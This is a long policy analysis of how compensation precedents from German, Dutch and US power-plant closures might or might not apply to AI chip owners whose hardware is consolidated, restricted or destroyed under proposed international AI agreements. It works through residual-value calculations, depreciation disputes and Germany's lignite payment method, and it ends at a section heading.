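# Where power-plant closure precedents mislead about compensating AI chip owners

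## What consolidating AI chips would involve, and what power-plant closures paid

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. It does many calculations in parallel, which makes it far more effective for this work than a traditional processor, according to AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. Most AI chips are in data centres, often by the thousand, and most belong to companies. Several proposed international agreements would slow or stop the development of advanced AI by controlling these chips. Some would require consolidation, which means bringing the chips into declared facilities where inspectors can monitor them.

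A government that orders an owner to move, restrict or destroy chips has to decide whether it owes the owner money, and how much. Governments have faced a similar decision over power plants. Germany closed its nuclear plants by law and is closing its coal plants, the Netherlands has banned coal from electricity production, and in the 1990s a number of US states changed the market rules under which utilities had built their plants. Many of the owners received money, and some sued because they thought they were owed more. These precedents look like a model for paying chip owners, but no published work appears to have tested that model in detail, so the arguments for and against it have to be drawn from the AI proposals and the closure laws.

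### Why inspectors would want the chips in known places

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It is a draft treaty with commentary, written for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them.

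Such limits mean little unless someone can check what the chips are doing, and nobody can do that reliably from a distance with current hardware. An owner could decline to install a firmware update or exploit a security flaw in the monitoring software. Inspectors therefore need physical access, so they must know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues call consolidation the only feasible option at present short of destroying all existing stockpiles. They think consolidation could become unnecessary once chips can report securely on their own use. Drawing on a 2024 estimate by other researchers, they estimate that developing this capability would take two to five years, plus more time to produce new chips or retrofit old ones.

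Consolidation would also make chips easier to put out of action if a state breaks the agreement, because they would be in a few known buildings. The 2025 draft uses the word "disable" here, a considerable change for owners from "destroy", which was used in an earlier set of notes on the same article, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements and found chip consolidation in only one, the MIRI draft. The other seven rely on measures such as inspections, licences and registries of chip locations. So how much there would be to compensate depends heavily on the agreement that states adopt.

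### Article V of the MIRI draft

The consolidation rules in Article V apply to any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if a fast enough connection links them, or if they work together on a task. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would therefore exceed the threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, compares a cluster at the threshold to that of a well-funded university lab, so the rules would affect universities and small firms as well as large cloud companies.

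The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, chips busy half the time), 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach the prohibited scale of 10²⁴. An owner of a smaller set could therefore cross the monitoring threshold unseen, but training at the prohibited scale would be impractical. Owners may keep smaller sets where they are, provided they do not network them into a larger cluster or rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the 16-chip threshold to 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision, which would bring in more owners after the agreement had started.

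Each state would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to locate, inventory and consolidate its covered clusters, and to submit a register of the chips by location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Any later transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval from the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that the draft sets up to run inspections. That agency could also tell a state to consolidate into fewer facilities, so owners who had already moved their chips might have to move them again.

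The timetable looks tight even by the drafters' own account. They expect states to find large data centres within days or weeks, but they concede that moving the chips could take longer because the receiving facilities might first have to build more capacity. They suggest consolidating in stages as an alternative, starting with data centres that hold over 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, then those with over 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones afterwards. However, they think stages would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

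The effect on owners depends mainly on the size of their cluster. A large data centre stays where it is, under private ownership, but is monitored. A smaller cluster may have to move into a larger data centre, with its owner continuing to use the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. The comparison is fair on convenience but weaker on money, because cloud customers chose the arrangement and did not buy the machines.

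Owners would keep their chips but could no longer use them for large-scale training. Under Article VII, the Coalition Technical Body could also restrict the speed of chips or of the connections between them. If it could not verify that chips were free of prohibited work, they would have to be turned off, and inspectors would confirm that they were. An owner might therefore keep legal title to chips but earn no income from them.

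Article V regulates how chips are destroyed but does not require anyone to destroy working ones. Broken, surplus and decommissioned chips count as functional until the Coalition Technical Body has coordinated certification of their destruction, and no state may destroy chips without oversight. Nobody may salvage or resell their components without express authorisation, which removes most of their scrap value. The drafters considered destroying the existing stock. A rogue project would then take longer to build a superintelligence, because it would first have to learn to make chips, but they do not think this gain is clearly worth losing every safe use of the chips.

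Article V contains no duty to pay owners. Its commentary mentions payment once, where it says the United States might consolidate chips under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, with "appropriate compensation". In US law, a taking is government action that seizes property or restricts it so heavily that the owner must be paid. The commentary gives no formula for the sum and names no fund to pay it from. MIRI's *Summary* covers all fifteen articles without mentioning payment to owners.

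### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a different proposal, called "Plan A". Its *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed some of the plan's text, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", open to the other side's auditors. Companies would go on training AI models and using them for business, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate, so a chip could keep more of its earning power under Plan A than under the MIRI draft. Astral Codex Ten describes inducements for states. Countries that join later would get data centres on their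 territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth. Rodriguez and Cox say in a video presentation of the plan that each country would regulate its own companies, which suggests that claims for payment would go first to national governments. They also estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that states could declare. If that is right, few chips may have to be moved.

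### What the closures paid

The power-plant closures differed in when and how owners were compensated. Germany's parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, to phase out nuclear power. Payment came only in 2021, after the Federal Constitutional Court had found part of the law unconstitutional and the Swedish company Vattenfall had brought an investor-state arbitration, in which a foreign investor claims damages from a state under an investment treaty. For coal, the German Coal Phase-out Act of 2020 provided for payment from the start, but the process depended on the fuel. Operators of hard-coal plants took part in reverse auctions, in which owners bid the payment they would accept for closing and the lowest bids win, while the government negotiated with the two main operators of lignite plants.

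The Dutch law of 2019 bans coal in electricity production from 2030, with earlier dates for the two oldest plants. It mostly gave owners time instead of money. US restructuring did not require any plant to close. Utilities had built plants expecting regulators to let them recover the cost from captive customers. When states let customers switch suppliers, some of those plants were worth less than the costs the utilities had yet to recover.

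| Case | What was closed or devalued | Who was paid | How the sum was set | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear exit | 17 reactors, from 2011 to 2023 | Vattenfall, RWE, EnBW and E.ON | Settlement covering electricity the firms could no longer produce and wasted investment (money spent in reliance on the earlier law) | About €2.43 billion |
| German hard coal | Plants whose owners won a closure auction | Winning bidders | Reverse auctions with a price cap | €317 million in the first round, for about 4.8 gigawatts |
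| German lignite | Plants closing in stages, by 2038 at the latest | RWE and LEAG | Negotiation, then statute and contract | Up to €4.35 billion: 2.6 billion for RWE, 1.75 billion for LEAG |
| Dutch coal ban | Five plants, one at the start of 2020 and the others by 2025 or 2030 | Vattenfall, for the Hemweg plant that had to close first | Lump sum for closing without a long transition | €52.5 million |
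| US electricity restructuring | Utility plants and contracts that lost value under competition | Utilities, mainly through charges on customers' bills | Regulators' estimates of unrecovered cost above market value, or the results of plant sales | No single total; estimates in the 1990s mostly ran from $100 billion to $200 billion |

The sums do not all measure the same thing. A winning bid in the hard-coal auctions reflects what an owner would accept, which may be well below what the plant was worth to the owner. The US figure is a range of forecast losses, which the utilities did not fully recover. The Dutch figure covers one plant out of five, because the law let the others run for years more and gave them no comparable payment at the outset.

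Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would cost about $630 billion new at the 2025 price of an H100. This figure is crude because the stock mixes different models, used chips are worth less than new ones, and neither the MIRI draft nor Plan A would take every chip out of service. Still, the three German programmes together total less than €10 billion. Only US restructuring involved losses anywhere near those from a general destruction of chips, and electricity customers paid the charges for it over a period of years.

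### Five differences

Chips are said to differ from power plants in five ways: they are mobile, owned across borders, quickly obsolete, valued on uncertain AI revenue, and restricted for security. Each claim is partly true, but some of the differences are smaller than they seem.

Chips, unlike power stations, can be moved. An energy regulator knows every large plant in the country, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Satellites reliably pick out data centres above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents and may miss smaller ones. A cluster of twenty or two hundred chips is therefore much easier to move and hide than a power station, though a vast data centre with its own power supply is about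 as hard to hide as one.

Ownership crosses borders for both AI chips and power plants, though to a greater degree for chips. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, which leaves many other countries dependent on machines under US jurisdiction. A chip can easily have its owner in one country, its location in a second and its main user in a third. The power-plant cases also involved foreign owners. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, and the German companies RWE and Uniper owned plants covered by the Dutch ban.

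Power plants and AI chips differ more clearly in how quickly they become obsolete. A coal plant can run for decades, whereas Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically have a life cycle of only a few years. A chip's residual value, meaning what it would still earn or sell for over the rest of its useful life, can disappear before a legal dispute over it is resolved. Germany's nuclear operators waited ten years between the 2011 law and the 2021 settlement. A chip in use at the start of a wait that long would probably have been scrap for years by the end.

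Revenue is harder to judge. Power plants sell a standard product with long price records and a forward market, although fuel and carbon prices still make their future earnings uncertain. A chip's revenue depends on what customers will pay for AI services, which change from year to year. The agreement would also alter the price, for instance by banning the most demanding uses or limiting production of new chips, as Article VI of the MIRI draft permits.

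The remaining difference is security. States would restrict chips because of what someone might build with them, and a government might argue that it owes nothing for removing a danger. That motive differs from the one behind the German and Dutch coal exits, which were meant to protect the climate, but it largely matches the one behind Germany's nuclear exit. Parliament adopted that exit to end the risk of a reactor accident. This protective purpose did not cancel the duty to pay, and the operators received about €2.43 billion. Unlike the power-plant closures, chip restrictions also involve rivalry between states, so a government might invoke a security exception, a treaty clause that frees a state from its obligations when it protects essential security interests.

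### When a lesson carries over

A lesson from a power-plant closure scheme applies to chips only if the condition that made the scheme work also holds for chips. None of these differences settles whether it does, because the scheme may have worked for reasons unrelated to that difference.

Germany could negotiate the lignite payments because two companies ran most of the plants and the government knew exactly what they owned. A government could probably bargain the same way with the few companies that own the largest data centres. The precedent does not extend to small owners, because a government could not negotiate with every university lab that has 20 chips in a basement.

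The Dutch gave owners of the newest coal plants ten years' notice, which was valuable because the plants could keep earning during that time. The 120 days in the MIRI draft would leave chip owners almost no time to earn, while a ten-year notice period would outlast most chips and leave the restriction with little effect. Under Plan A, owners could still earn something by selling AI services from monitored data centres, so permission to keep operating might replace some of the cash.

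## What an owner loses when chips are moved, restricted or destroyed

When a law closes a coal plant, the owner loses everything the plant would have earned afterwards. Most of the measures in the AI proposals are milder. Inspectors might enter a data centre and leave the chips where they are. The owner might have to move the chips to another building, or stop using them for certain work, or in the extreme case switch them off. Only destruction takes away all of the chips' future earnings from the first day. A payment rule copied from the closure laws would therefore fit destruction, but it would overpay most owners whose chips are inspected, moved or restricted.

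### Inspection, relocation, limits on use and destruction

Inspection in place costs the owner least. Under the plan on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, a monitored data centre could continue work unrelated to AI, or permitted AI work such as running old models. The owner would pay staff to keep the register and escort inspectors, and would lose some computing time during visits. States would also avoid housing AI chips with unrelated chips, because mixed facilities are harder to verify, although according to the plan, separating them may be more trouble than it is worth. An owner who had to split up a mixed data centre would face substantial costs.

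Inspection also reveals commercial secrets. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) had to reconstruct the company's fleet from public data, even though Meta has disclosed more about its chip counts than its rivals have. A treaty register would contain much of what he was trying to estimate. Nobody has a good price for this information, and strict confidentiality rules for inspectors would probably protect owners better than compensation.

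Relocation brings transport costs, a period without income and, for owners who used their own buildings, hosting fees. None of the closure precedents covers relocation, because a power station cannot move. Owners must use a declared facility, so if only a few facilities qualify, their operators could charge what they like unless the state caps the fee.

A limit on use takes away the value of the forbidden uses, which varies by chip. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), some of the heaviest inference (running finished AI models for users) works best on the newest systems, while older H100s can still be the best value for training. A ban on large-scale training could therefore take away a larger share of the value of older chips than of newer ones. The nearest power-sector precedent is US electricity restructuring, where utilities kept their plants but lost part of the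 revenue. If the limit tightens until the chips must be switched off, the owner still has to pay for the space they occupy.

When chips are destroyed, the owner loses their whole residual value. The German plant closures are a fair comparison, except that the owner of a dismantled plant can still sell the steel and land, while chips destroyed under the MIRI draft would leave almost nothing to sell.

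### The formula, and 1,000 chips

As a formula, residual value is future rent less running cost, with later years discounted because money is worth less the longer the owner waits for it, plus any scrap value:

V = Σ [h × (rₜ − c) / (1 + d)ᵗ] + S / (1 + d)ᵀ

V is the residual value of one chip, h the hours per year that the owner rents it out, rₜ the hourly rent t years from now, c the hourly running cost, d the discount rate, S the scrap value and T the remaining life in years, over which the sum runs. The chip's life ends when the rent no longer covers the running cost, or sooner if the owner could earn more by giving its space and power to a newer chip. The purchase price does not appear in the formula.

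An owner who bought 1,000 H100s in October 2023 would have spent $40 million, based on the price of $40,000 each that Zeoli (2026) gives in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*. That price includes a share of the server, network and storage. Zeoli assumes that the chips are busy 70% of the time, or 6,132 hours a year, and cost $0.40 an hour to run, nearly all of it for colocation (rented space in someone else's data centre). At the spot rents of the period, each chip netted $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. For years four to six, Zeoli assumes a contract rent of $2.35 an hour, which leaves about $12,000 per chip each year.

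The table discounts those amounts at 6% a year after inflation, the cost of capital that *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates for large technology companies. It spreads each year's income evenly over the year and sets scrap value at zero. The last column gives the book value, the purchase price less depreciation in equal instalments over six years.

| Age of the chips | Date | Residual value of 1,000 chips | Book value |
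|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | April 2024 | $74 million | $37 million |
| 24 months | October 2025 | $45 million | $27 million |
| 48 months | October 2027 (projected) | $23 million | $13 million |

At six months the chips were worth nearly twice what the owner had paid, because they had arrived during a shortage, so it matters which measure of value is used. The formula measures what a chip will earn for its owner, which Rajgopal calls value in use. He distinguishes this from exit value, the price a buyer would pay today, and from replacement value, the cost of buying the same computing power new. In an ordinary market an owner who loses a chip can buy another, so the loss is roughly the replacement value plus the income missed while waiting for delivery. If an agreement also limits the supply of new chips, the owner can't replace the lost chip, and the loss rises towards value in use.

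The example also separates claims for wasted investment from claims for lost profit, which look similar in a power-plant case. These chips had earned back their purchase price after about 17 months. By October 2025 their owner could hardly have claimed for wasted investment, one of the items in the German nuclear settlement, but could have claimed $45 million in lost profit. Someone who paid the same $40,000 per chip in 2026 and rented each one out at $2.35 an hour would need about 40 months to recover the price. Owners of identical chips could therefore have very different claims for wasted investment, depending on when they bought.

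The figures above use rents that became known later. The market bottomed in October 2025, when one-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis. An assessor who projected that rent over the four remaining years would have arrived at $28 million, well short of $45 million. By March 2026 the rent had risen to $2.35, and the same method would have given about $39 million, even though the chips were five months older.

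The assumed chip life matters even more. After 48 months, the cluster is worth nothing if chips last four years, $23 million if they last six, and $43 million if they last eight at the same rent. If rents instead fall by 18% a year after the fourth year, the value with a six-year life drops to $16 million.

### What each measure would cost this owner

Suppose the order came in October 2025, when the residual value was $45 million. The building times in the table come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The other assumptions are illustrative and have no source.

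| Measure | Assumption | Loss | Share of residual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection in place | The chips stop for one week a year | $0.9 million | 2% |
| Relocation to existing space | Three months without income | $3.6 million | 8% |
| Relocation to a site not yet built | 18 to 30 months without income | $20 million to $31 million | 44% to 67% |
| Limit on use | Rent falls by a quarter | $13.5 million | 30% |
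| Permanent switch-off | No further income | $45 million, plus storage | Over 100% |
| Destruction | No further income, no scrap | $45 million | 100% |

Moving the chips would also add staff and transport costs, and possibly hosting costs. This owner already rents space, so a move may not raise the running cost much. An owner who had used their own building could face a new hosting fee, which would total about $8 million over the four years at Zeoli's colocation rate of $0.36 an hour.

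Relocation has by far the widest range of possible losses, and the loss depends almost entirely on whether a data centre at the destination has room for the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new US data centre takes about 18 months to start operating if it generates its own power and about 30 months if it waits for a grid connection. Chips stored for that long lose around half their value or more. A government could therefore order relocation, believing it to be a mild measure, and cause most of the loss that destruction would.

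The same authors' model estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data centre about $543 million, or only about 5.5% of its lifetime value, whereas one idle year costs 31% in the example above. The loss is smaller when a site is late because the developer normally takes delivery of chips at the end of construction, so most of the spending is postponed along with the income. An owner under a relocation order has already paid for the chips, which age whether or not anyone uses them. Planners who use delay cost estimates from data centre construction would badly underestimate this owner's loss.

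When limits on use lower a chip's rent, its residual value falls by a larger percentage, because the running cost stays the same. A 25% fall in rent reduces the residual value by 30%. It is much harder to estimate how far a given ban would lower rents, since the agreement would change both the supply of chips and the demand for them.

Switching chips off may be worse for an owner than destroying them, even though it can be reversed. If the chips have to stay in a monitored hall, this owner would keep paying roughly $2 million a year for the space, and the option to switch them back on loses most of its value within a few years. A state that wants to keep that option open for its own purposes has a good reason to pay for the storage.

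### The same delay for a coal plant

For comparison with the chips, suppose a coal plant runs for 40 years and earns the same net amount every year, and that we value it using the same 6% discount rate. Real plants earn less evenly, but this simple case is enough to show what happens when an assessor values the asset two years late.

| Asset on the original valuation date | Life remaining | Fall in value over the next two years |
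|---|---|---|
| Chips, 6 months old | 5.5 years | 47% |
| Chips, 24 months old | 4 years | 50% |
| Chips, 48 months old | 2 years | 100% |
| Coal plant, 2 years old | 38 years | 2% |
| Coal plant, 20 years old | 20 years | 6% |
| Coal plant, 36 years old | 4 years | 47% |

A $45 million claim for two-year-old chips falls to $23 million, while a claim of the same size for a 20-year-old coal plant falls to $43 million.

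The fall in value does not hurt an owner who keeps using the chips, because the owner earns the difference in the meantime, but it does hurt one whose chips are already off. If the state switches the chips off in October 2025 and an assessor values them as they stand in October 2027, the owner bears half the loss without compensation only because the process was slow. Disputes over power plants have lasted far longer than two years. A plant-closure law can be vague about the valuation date without doing much damage, but a law on chips would have to set it as the day the chips stop earning and add interest from then on.

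The last row shows that how fast an asset loses value depends more on its remaining life than on its technology. A coal plant with four years left loses value about as fast as a chip with four years left. So among the Dutch plants, Hemweg, one of the two oldest, is a closer comparison for chips than the newer plants that could run for another decade.

### How quickly do chips lose their value?

Everything so far assumes a six-year life, which roughly matches the large cloud companies' assumptions. According to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*, they write down much of their new equipment over five or six years. Their estimates differ from one another and have been changing.

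In January 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and network equipment from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation for the year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon attributed the change to a faster pace of technological development, particularly in AI, as quoted in the investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million at the end of 2024, mainly for servers it had decided to retire early.

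In the same month, Meta instead lengthened the estimated useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. It has since extended the estimate for some non-AI servers to seven years, according to the business news site CTech. Microsoft (2026), in its annual report for the year to June, gives a range of two to six years for servers and network equipment.

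If a government paid owners the book value of their chips, these disagreements over useful life would affect how much each owner received. After 48 months, the $40 million cluster has a book value of $8 million on Amazon's shortened life, $10.9 million on Meta's and $13.3 million on a six-year life. For identical chips, the company that assumed the longest life would receive the most. Owners who expected the scheme would also have a reason to lengthen their estimates. A power-plant scheme would have the same problem in principle, but a one-year difference in a 40-year life changes book value little.

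Critics think even five or six years is too long. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to *The Useful Life Question*, he calculates that this would inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%. Both Burry and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have a stake in the argument. Nadella has answered the general charge by saying that software can keep old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal.

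Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "obsolete". A critique reported by Fortune (2026) treats an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running cost, cost of capital and yearly depreciation. That test is sensible for an investor judging a purchase but wrong for compensation, because the owner has already spent the purchase price and will keep the chip running as long as it brings in more than it costs to run. A chip that fails the investor's test can therefore still have substantial residual value, which the owner would lose if a state destroyed it.

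Physical wear is a weaker reason to expect short chip lives than it may seem. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats an estimate, attributed to an anonymous AI architect at Google, that the chips last one to three years under heavy use. It also cites Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who says the company's own AI chips are still fully used after seven or eight years. Zeoli found records from a US academic cluster where staff replaced six of 1,056 cards, over 146 days for the H100s and 895 days for the older A100s, which is less than 1% a year. Cloud companies withdrew three earlier generations of Nvidia chips after about seven, eight and nine years, and according to Zeoli, chip failure was not the reason for any of these withdrawals.

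The rent a chip earns falls early in its life. By Zeoli's figures, an H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 by early 2025. The A100 has a longer price record. Amazon's cloud business offered it at $4.10 an hour in 2020, and in 2026 it rents for $1.02 to $1.58, an average decline of about 18% a year. Even so, a six-year-old A100 earns around three times its running cost, and the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 that will keep A100s in use until 2029.

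Rents stopped falling for a while in 2026. H100 contract rents rose from $1.70 to $2.35 in five months, and SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. The firm helps to arrange rentals as well as track them, so it may see the market from the sellers' side, but other data also show a rise. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collected posted prices from 75 providers. The median for chips released between 2020 and 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, though the median for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of listings changes from month to month, so small movements in these medians mean little.

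There is less evidence on resale prices. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg as saying in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Zuckerberg gave no price, and he runs one of the largest fleets of these chips. Rajgopal warns that few used AI chips change hands and that shortages and gluts swing the price, so a single sale, high or low, is poor evidence of a chip's value. For rentals, Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, found on-demand offers for an H100 from about $2 to $12 an hour, depending on the provider and terms. An owner and a government could therefore each use a real market price and still disagree widely about what a chip is worth.

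A chip loses value faster than a power station and may bring in half of its lifetime earnings in its first two years. But it remains worth running for perhaps seven to nine years, longer than the "few years" that Scher and colleagues mention, and its value can rise when computing power is scarce. A scheme that declared chips worthless after three or four years would therefore underpay their owners. Lowering the payment by the same amount each year would not reflect the steep early fall in value or a rebound like the one in 2026.

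### The building, the grid connection and the contracts

A data centre also contains things that, like a power station, age slowly and cannot be moved. Microsoft's annual report puts the life of its buildings at five to 15 years. *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the company is raising its estimate for data centres and offices from 15 years to 25, starting with its 2027 financial year, which began in July 2026. The new estimate is more than four times the longest life Microsoft assumes for a server. A two-year-old building with a 25-year life, valued in the same way as the coal plant, loses about 4% of its value over a two-year delay.

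The sums are large. At the end of 2025, Meta had $98.0 billion of servers and network equipment at original cost, $55.6 billion of buildings, and another $50.5 billion under construction, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Chips and other computing equipment make up a much larger share of the total in a new data centre built for AI, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at the large majority of capital spending.

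In their model, the site lasts 12 years and the chips are replaced every four, so one building houses three generations. If an agreement ends AI work at a site in its second year, it is unclear whether the owner has lost only the income from the chips in the building or also the profit on the two generations that would have followed, a question that power-plant owners rarely face. The owner has not bought those later chips and can put the money to other uses, so a claim for all of the profit on them looks weak. But the owner has already paid for the building and designed it to serve all three generations, so a claim for its unused years is close to the claims for wasted investment that Germany paid its nuclear operators.

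Many companies lease their sites instead. In a filing published by the SEC (2026), the US securities regulator, Meta listed about $183 billion of lease commitments that had not yet begun at the end of March 2026, mostly for data centres, with terms of up to 30 years. A company that lost its chips could still owe rent for decades, and could also remain bound by long-term contracts to buy electricity. A state could reduce this continuing loss by helping the company end the contracts or find another tenant, which may be cheaper than compensating it for every remaining year.

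The grid connection may keep its value after the chips have gone. IFP, a US think tank, recommends building AI data centres at coal sites close to retirement because they already have the heavy electrical infrastructure, and it notes that a new US transmission line takes ten years to build on average. An emptied data centre's connection may likewise be useful to a factory or another data centre. In the formula, S is close to zero for the chips but could be the largest term for the site, and a fair payment would subtract it.

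The price of a grid connection depends on how many come onto the market. If the agreement only moves small clusters into larger buildings, demand for power stays strong and the emptied sites should sell well. If it shuts down AI data centres in general, thousands of megawatts of grid capacity become available at once, after the highest bidders have left the market.

Governments can find the buildings that house AI chips, find out who owns them and value each building separately, much as Germany did with its lignite plants. They can take their time, because a building's value changes little over a year of negotiation. A compensation law could therefore split the claim, requiring quick payment for the chips at their value on the day they stop earning, and a later settlement for the site once it is clear whether anyone else wants it.

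## Pricing lost AI revenue

Any payment for a chip depends on a forecast of what the chip would have earned. Germany had to make such a forecast for its lignite plants and defend it to the European Commission, which must approve State aid under EU law (public money that gives a company an advantage it would not get in the market). For plant closures, the Commission checks that the owner does not receive more than it loses. It doubted Germany's first calculation and accepted the second, largely because the second used prices from a futures market. Chips do not yet have a market that could supply comparable prices.

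### How Germany calculated the lignite payments

Germany compared each plant's profits with and without the closure law. An assessor estimated how much electricity the plant would have produced in a year, multiplied it by the power price less the cost of fuel and carbon allowances, and subtracted fixed costs. The assessor repeated this for every year between the closure date in the law and the date when the owner would have closed the plant anyway, then discounted the yearly amounts at 7.5% and added them up to get the present value of the lost profits.

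The result depends heavily on power and carbon prices. The table applies the method to a 300-megawatt unit, using average prices from *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024), which covers RWE. It also uses the figures Germany used for mining costs (€6.20 per megawatt-hour of heat in the fuel) and the plant's fixed costs (€60,000 per megawatt a year). At 40% efficiency, generating a megawatt-hour of electricity takes €15.50 of lignite and emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide. The 7,000 running hours a year are illustrative.

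| Year | Power price per MWh | Carbon price per tonne | Margin per MWh | Annual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €30.50 | €25 | −€10 | −€39 million |
| 2021 | €96.80 | €53 | €28 | €41 million |
| 2022 | €235.40 | €81 | €139 | €273 million |

A real operator would have cut output in 2020 instead of running at a loss all year. It would also have sold much of its 2022 output in advance at lower prices. Even so, an assessor in 2020 would have reached a very different conclusion about the same plant than an assessor in 2022.

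In its first calculation, Germany tried to avoid this problem by looking decades ahead. Its consultants simulated hourly power prices up to 2040 and assumed that, without the law, RWE's plants would have run for 48 to 70 years, the last of them until 2061. According to the European Commission's *State Aid SA.53625 (2020/N)* (2021), this put RWE's lost profits at €1.525 billion in present value, while its payment was then worth €1.337 billion. But without four plants that were due to close after 2030, the lost profits fell to €640 million, less than half of the payment.

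The Commission doubted most of the inputs. A separate study that Germany had commissioned assumed plant lives of only 40 to 55 years. Germany had claimed 14 years of lost profits for the Niederaußem D unit but could not confirm that it met the pollution standards due in 2021. The carbon prices came from a 2018 forecast, before prices rose sharply in 2019. Germany argued that a 7.5% discount rate was high enough to cover the uncertainty, but the Commission questioned whether the scheme also needed a way to correct the forecast later. The Commission had detailed data for only two plants and nothing to show how different prices would change the result.

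In December 2022 Germany submitted a new calculation that covered a much shorter period. It included nine units closing by March 2025 and counted profits only up to the end of 2026. For units that had already closed, it used futures prices from the two weeks before each closure, and for the others it used prices from two weeks in late 2022. Lignite operators typically sell their power up to three years ahead, so RWE could have locked in much of this profit by selling its output and buying carbon allowances on the exchange. The new calculation also included the full cost of mining, which the Commission thought the first had understated.

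RWE's lost profits now came to €2.2 billion, while the payment was worth €1.7 billion in present value. The Commission disregarded the profits claimed for 2026 because RWE could not plausibly have locked them in, but the remaining lost profits still exceeded the payment. The Commission approved the full €2.6 billion payment in December 2023.

Germany had written the €2.6 billion into the 2020 law, and both calculations were attempts to justify that fixed sum. In the first, RWE's lost profits exceeded the payment only if its plants would otherwise have run until 2051, but in the second, the profits up to 2025 were enough. Higher power prices probably explain most of the difference. In the second calculation, Germany claimed nothing for Niederaußem D, which closed at the end of 2020, before prices rose. The method is therefore better at testing whether a negotiated sum is too high than at producing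 the right sum. A government negotiating with a few large chip owners could use it for the same test.

### LEAG's payment depends on later profits

Under EU guidelines, a state must normally update its calculation if a coal plant closes more than three years after the award of compensation. The RWE units that Germany relied on closed within three years, but LEAG's plants will close between 2028 and 2038. Germany therefore changed LEAG's payment, and the Commission approved the revised payment in November 2025.

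LEAG receives its payment in two stages, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*. The first covers the extra costs of early closure, such as support for employees and additional work on the mines. The second is a true-up, a correction made once actual prices are known. It covers lost profits, which a formula will determine when the plants close. The total cannot exceed €1.75 billion, so LEAG bears the loss if its plants would have been more profitable than expected.

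Clean Energy Wire's *Germany expects EU approval for eastern coal plant operator's compensation* reports that LEAG gets back €377 million it had paid into funds for restoring mines, plus €91.5 million a year from 2025 to 2029. Payments could then continue until 2042 if the federal network regulator finds that LEAG lost profits. Earlier in the talks, the economy ministry had put the social and mining costs at about €1.2 billion and the lost profits at about €550 million, so less than a third of the total depended on the power market.

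Compensation under the amended law is cheap to administer. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2025), a committee report on the law, estimates that the regulator will need four more posts, costing about €0.6 million a year, and about €0.8 million for outside experts. But the regulator deals with only one company, and electricity prices are public.

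### The Texas true-up

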